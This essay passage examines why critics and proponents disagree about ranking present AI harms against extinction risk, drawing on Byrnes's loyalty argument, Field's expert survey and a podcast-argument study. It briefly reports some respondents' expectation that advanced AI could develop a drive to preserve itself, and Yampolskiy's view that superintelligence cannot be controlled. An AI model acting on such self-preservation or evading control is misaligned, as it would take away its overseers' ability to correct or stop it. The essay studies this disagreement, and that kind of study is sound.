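The moral reasons appeared before anyone needed them for this dispute, which suggests they were sincere. But every text that ranks present harms above extinction also calls extinction distant or imaginary, so it is reasonable to suspect that the ranking did not rest on the moral reasons alone, at least for readers who found it persuasive. The most direct test would be to ask the critics what they would fund first if they thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

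### Loyalty to a group

Steven Byrnes, who thinks the risk of extinction is real, explains the distraction claim in terms of status. He points out that nobody complains that talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people usually care about both. But an American on the left might well call the war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because the people who want that war oppose her on almost everything else.

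Byrnes thinks something similar may be happening with AI, though not consciously. If society acts on the risk of extinction, people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for decades, gain respect and their other opinions gain influence, while people who reject the warning, such as Gebru, lose respect, as do the causes they care about. Someone who wants action on biased software may therefore oppose action on extinction risk without comparing the two dangers.

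DAIR's statement gives him some support. It identifies the Future of Life Institute with longtermism, which it calls a dangerous ideology, and a footnote mentions eugenics. But it also endorses some of the institute's recommendations, which would be odd if only loyalty mattered.

One reader offered Byrnes a simpler explanation of the hostility by imagining a police reformer who discovers that a large movement blames police misconduct on demonic possession. She would call this a distraction because she doesn't believe in demons, and she might dislike the movement for spreading a harmful mistake. Byrnes replied that people are usually gentler with mistaken allies. For example, a climate scientist who meets an environmentalist with mystical ideas about the Earth will tend to stress what they agree on.

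The reader's explanation and Byrnes's could both be true, since disagreement often creates the hostility that later keeps it going. We could distinguish them by how the reformer responds to good evidence of demons. We would expect her to change her mind if she had been reacting to a bad argument, but to wait for her friends to change theirs if she had been protecting her group.

Ordinary party politics seems to explain less. Byrnes reports that in an American survey about extinction from AI, the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents never differed by more than six percentage points. Loyalty can also affect the other side, because anyone who has built a career on warning about extinction would lose respect if the danger turned out to be small.

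### What experts say they disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who replied, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of misuse or disasters that don't require AGI. For these people, the belief that AGI is far away doesn't settle whether catastrophic risks deserve attention.

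Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risk. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. People who knew more AI safety vocabulary worried more, and Field suggests that much skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, which goes beyond his evidence. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that things like power help with almost any goal, correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, or about 5% of the variation. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried.

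He then gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an argument for five minutes is also very different from watching AI agents break into a company.

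About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Most importantly, respondents didn't have to choose between present harms and catastrophe. One volunteered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is a moral reason for such a choice, but the survey didn't measure how many others shared it.

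*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, studies the question using public conversations. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme. The September 2026 version covers episodes up to March 2026. Two models broke each argument into premises, and a third combined their answers. The researchers then used the models to find where the reasoning of optimists and pessimists first diverged.

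On existential risk, 40.1% of these points were claims about causes, such as whether a mistake with AI would be recoverable. Another 25.7% were forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake.

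The researchers compared people who are optimistic about extinction risk with people who are pessimistic about it, not people who want to fund work on present harms first with people who want to fund work on catastrophe first. Their results therefore don't show that critics who appeal to justice are really arguing about facts. Two people could agree that extinction is unacceptable and that its probability is 2%, and still disagree about whether wronged families should come first.

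Values did matter in some of the arguments about jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate many jobs, but they disagree about what society owes the people who lose out if the average person gains. Their disagreement is close to the distributive argument for present harms.

The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of everyone in the dispute. Language models also had to supply 42.5% of the premises about values, because the speakers left them unstated, and the models can get such premises wrong. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but it doesn't show why the speakers hold their views, and the researchers make no claim about their reasons.

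### Would a stall change the other side's priorities?

People who put catastrophe first should face the same test in reverse. Would they keep their ranking if AI stopped improving for twenty years? Some easily could. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and if such control is impossible, it will still be impossible after twenty years. A longtermist who cares about trillions of future people also has little reason to change the ranking if the danger comes two decades later.

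Someone who wants to prevent catastrophe for the sake of people alive now should be much more willing to change her mind. Many of them would die of other causes during the stall. In the earlier example, the funder should prefer safety work to averting 1,000 grave present harms only if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.125%. If a stall convinced her that the risk to people now living had fallen from 1% to 0.05%, the safety work would save only 400 expected lives, and she should avert the present harms. (She might still worry about misuse, because criminals would keep the models they already had.)

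Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argue that concern about AI doesn't have to depend on the danger being imminent, since safety research may take even longer than building superintelligence. That justifies starting the research early, but not putting it ahead of everything else, and they reject the idea that one has to choose. They classify skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so their survey is a poor guide to whether any of the skeptics might be right.

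Yudkowsky was already worried about superintelligence when AI was still weak. In 2004, he published a proposal for what goals a superintelligent system should have, so ChatGPT can't have caused his concern, and a stall in AI progress might not end it. The same can't be said of people who became worried after 2022. Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers, but they were much more likely than other respondents to think that existing methods could produce AGI. A long stall would contradict that belief, just as rapid progress contradicts something many skeptics believed.

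If progress raises someone's estimate of the risk, a stall has to lower it. Her estimate today should be the average of the estimates she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each result is:

estimate now = chance of progress × estimate after progress + chance of a stall × estimate after a stall

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, thinks progress and a stall equally likely, and would raise her estimate to 8% after progress. She must then be willing to lower it to 2% after a stall, because the two possible estimates have to average 5%. By the same arithmetic, a skeptic who takes every disappointing model as a sign that catastrophe is unlikely must become more worried when a model exceeds her expectations, even if she still puts present harms first for reasons of justice.
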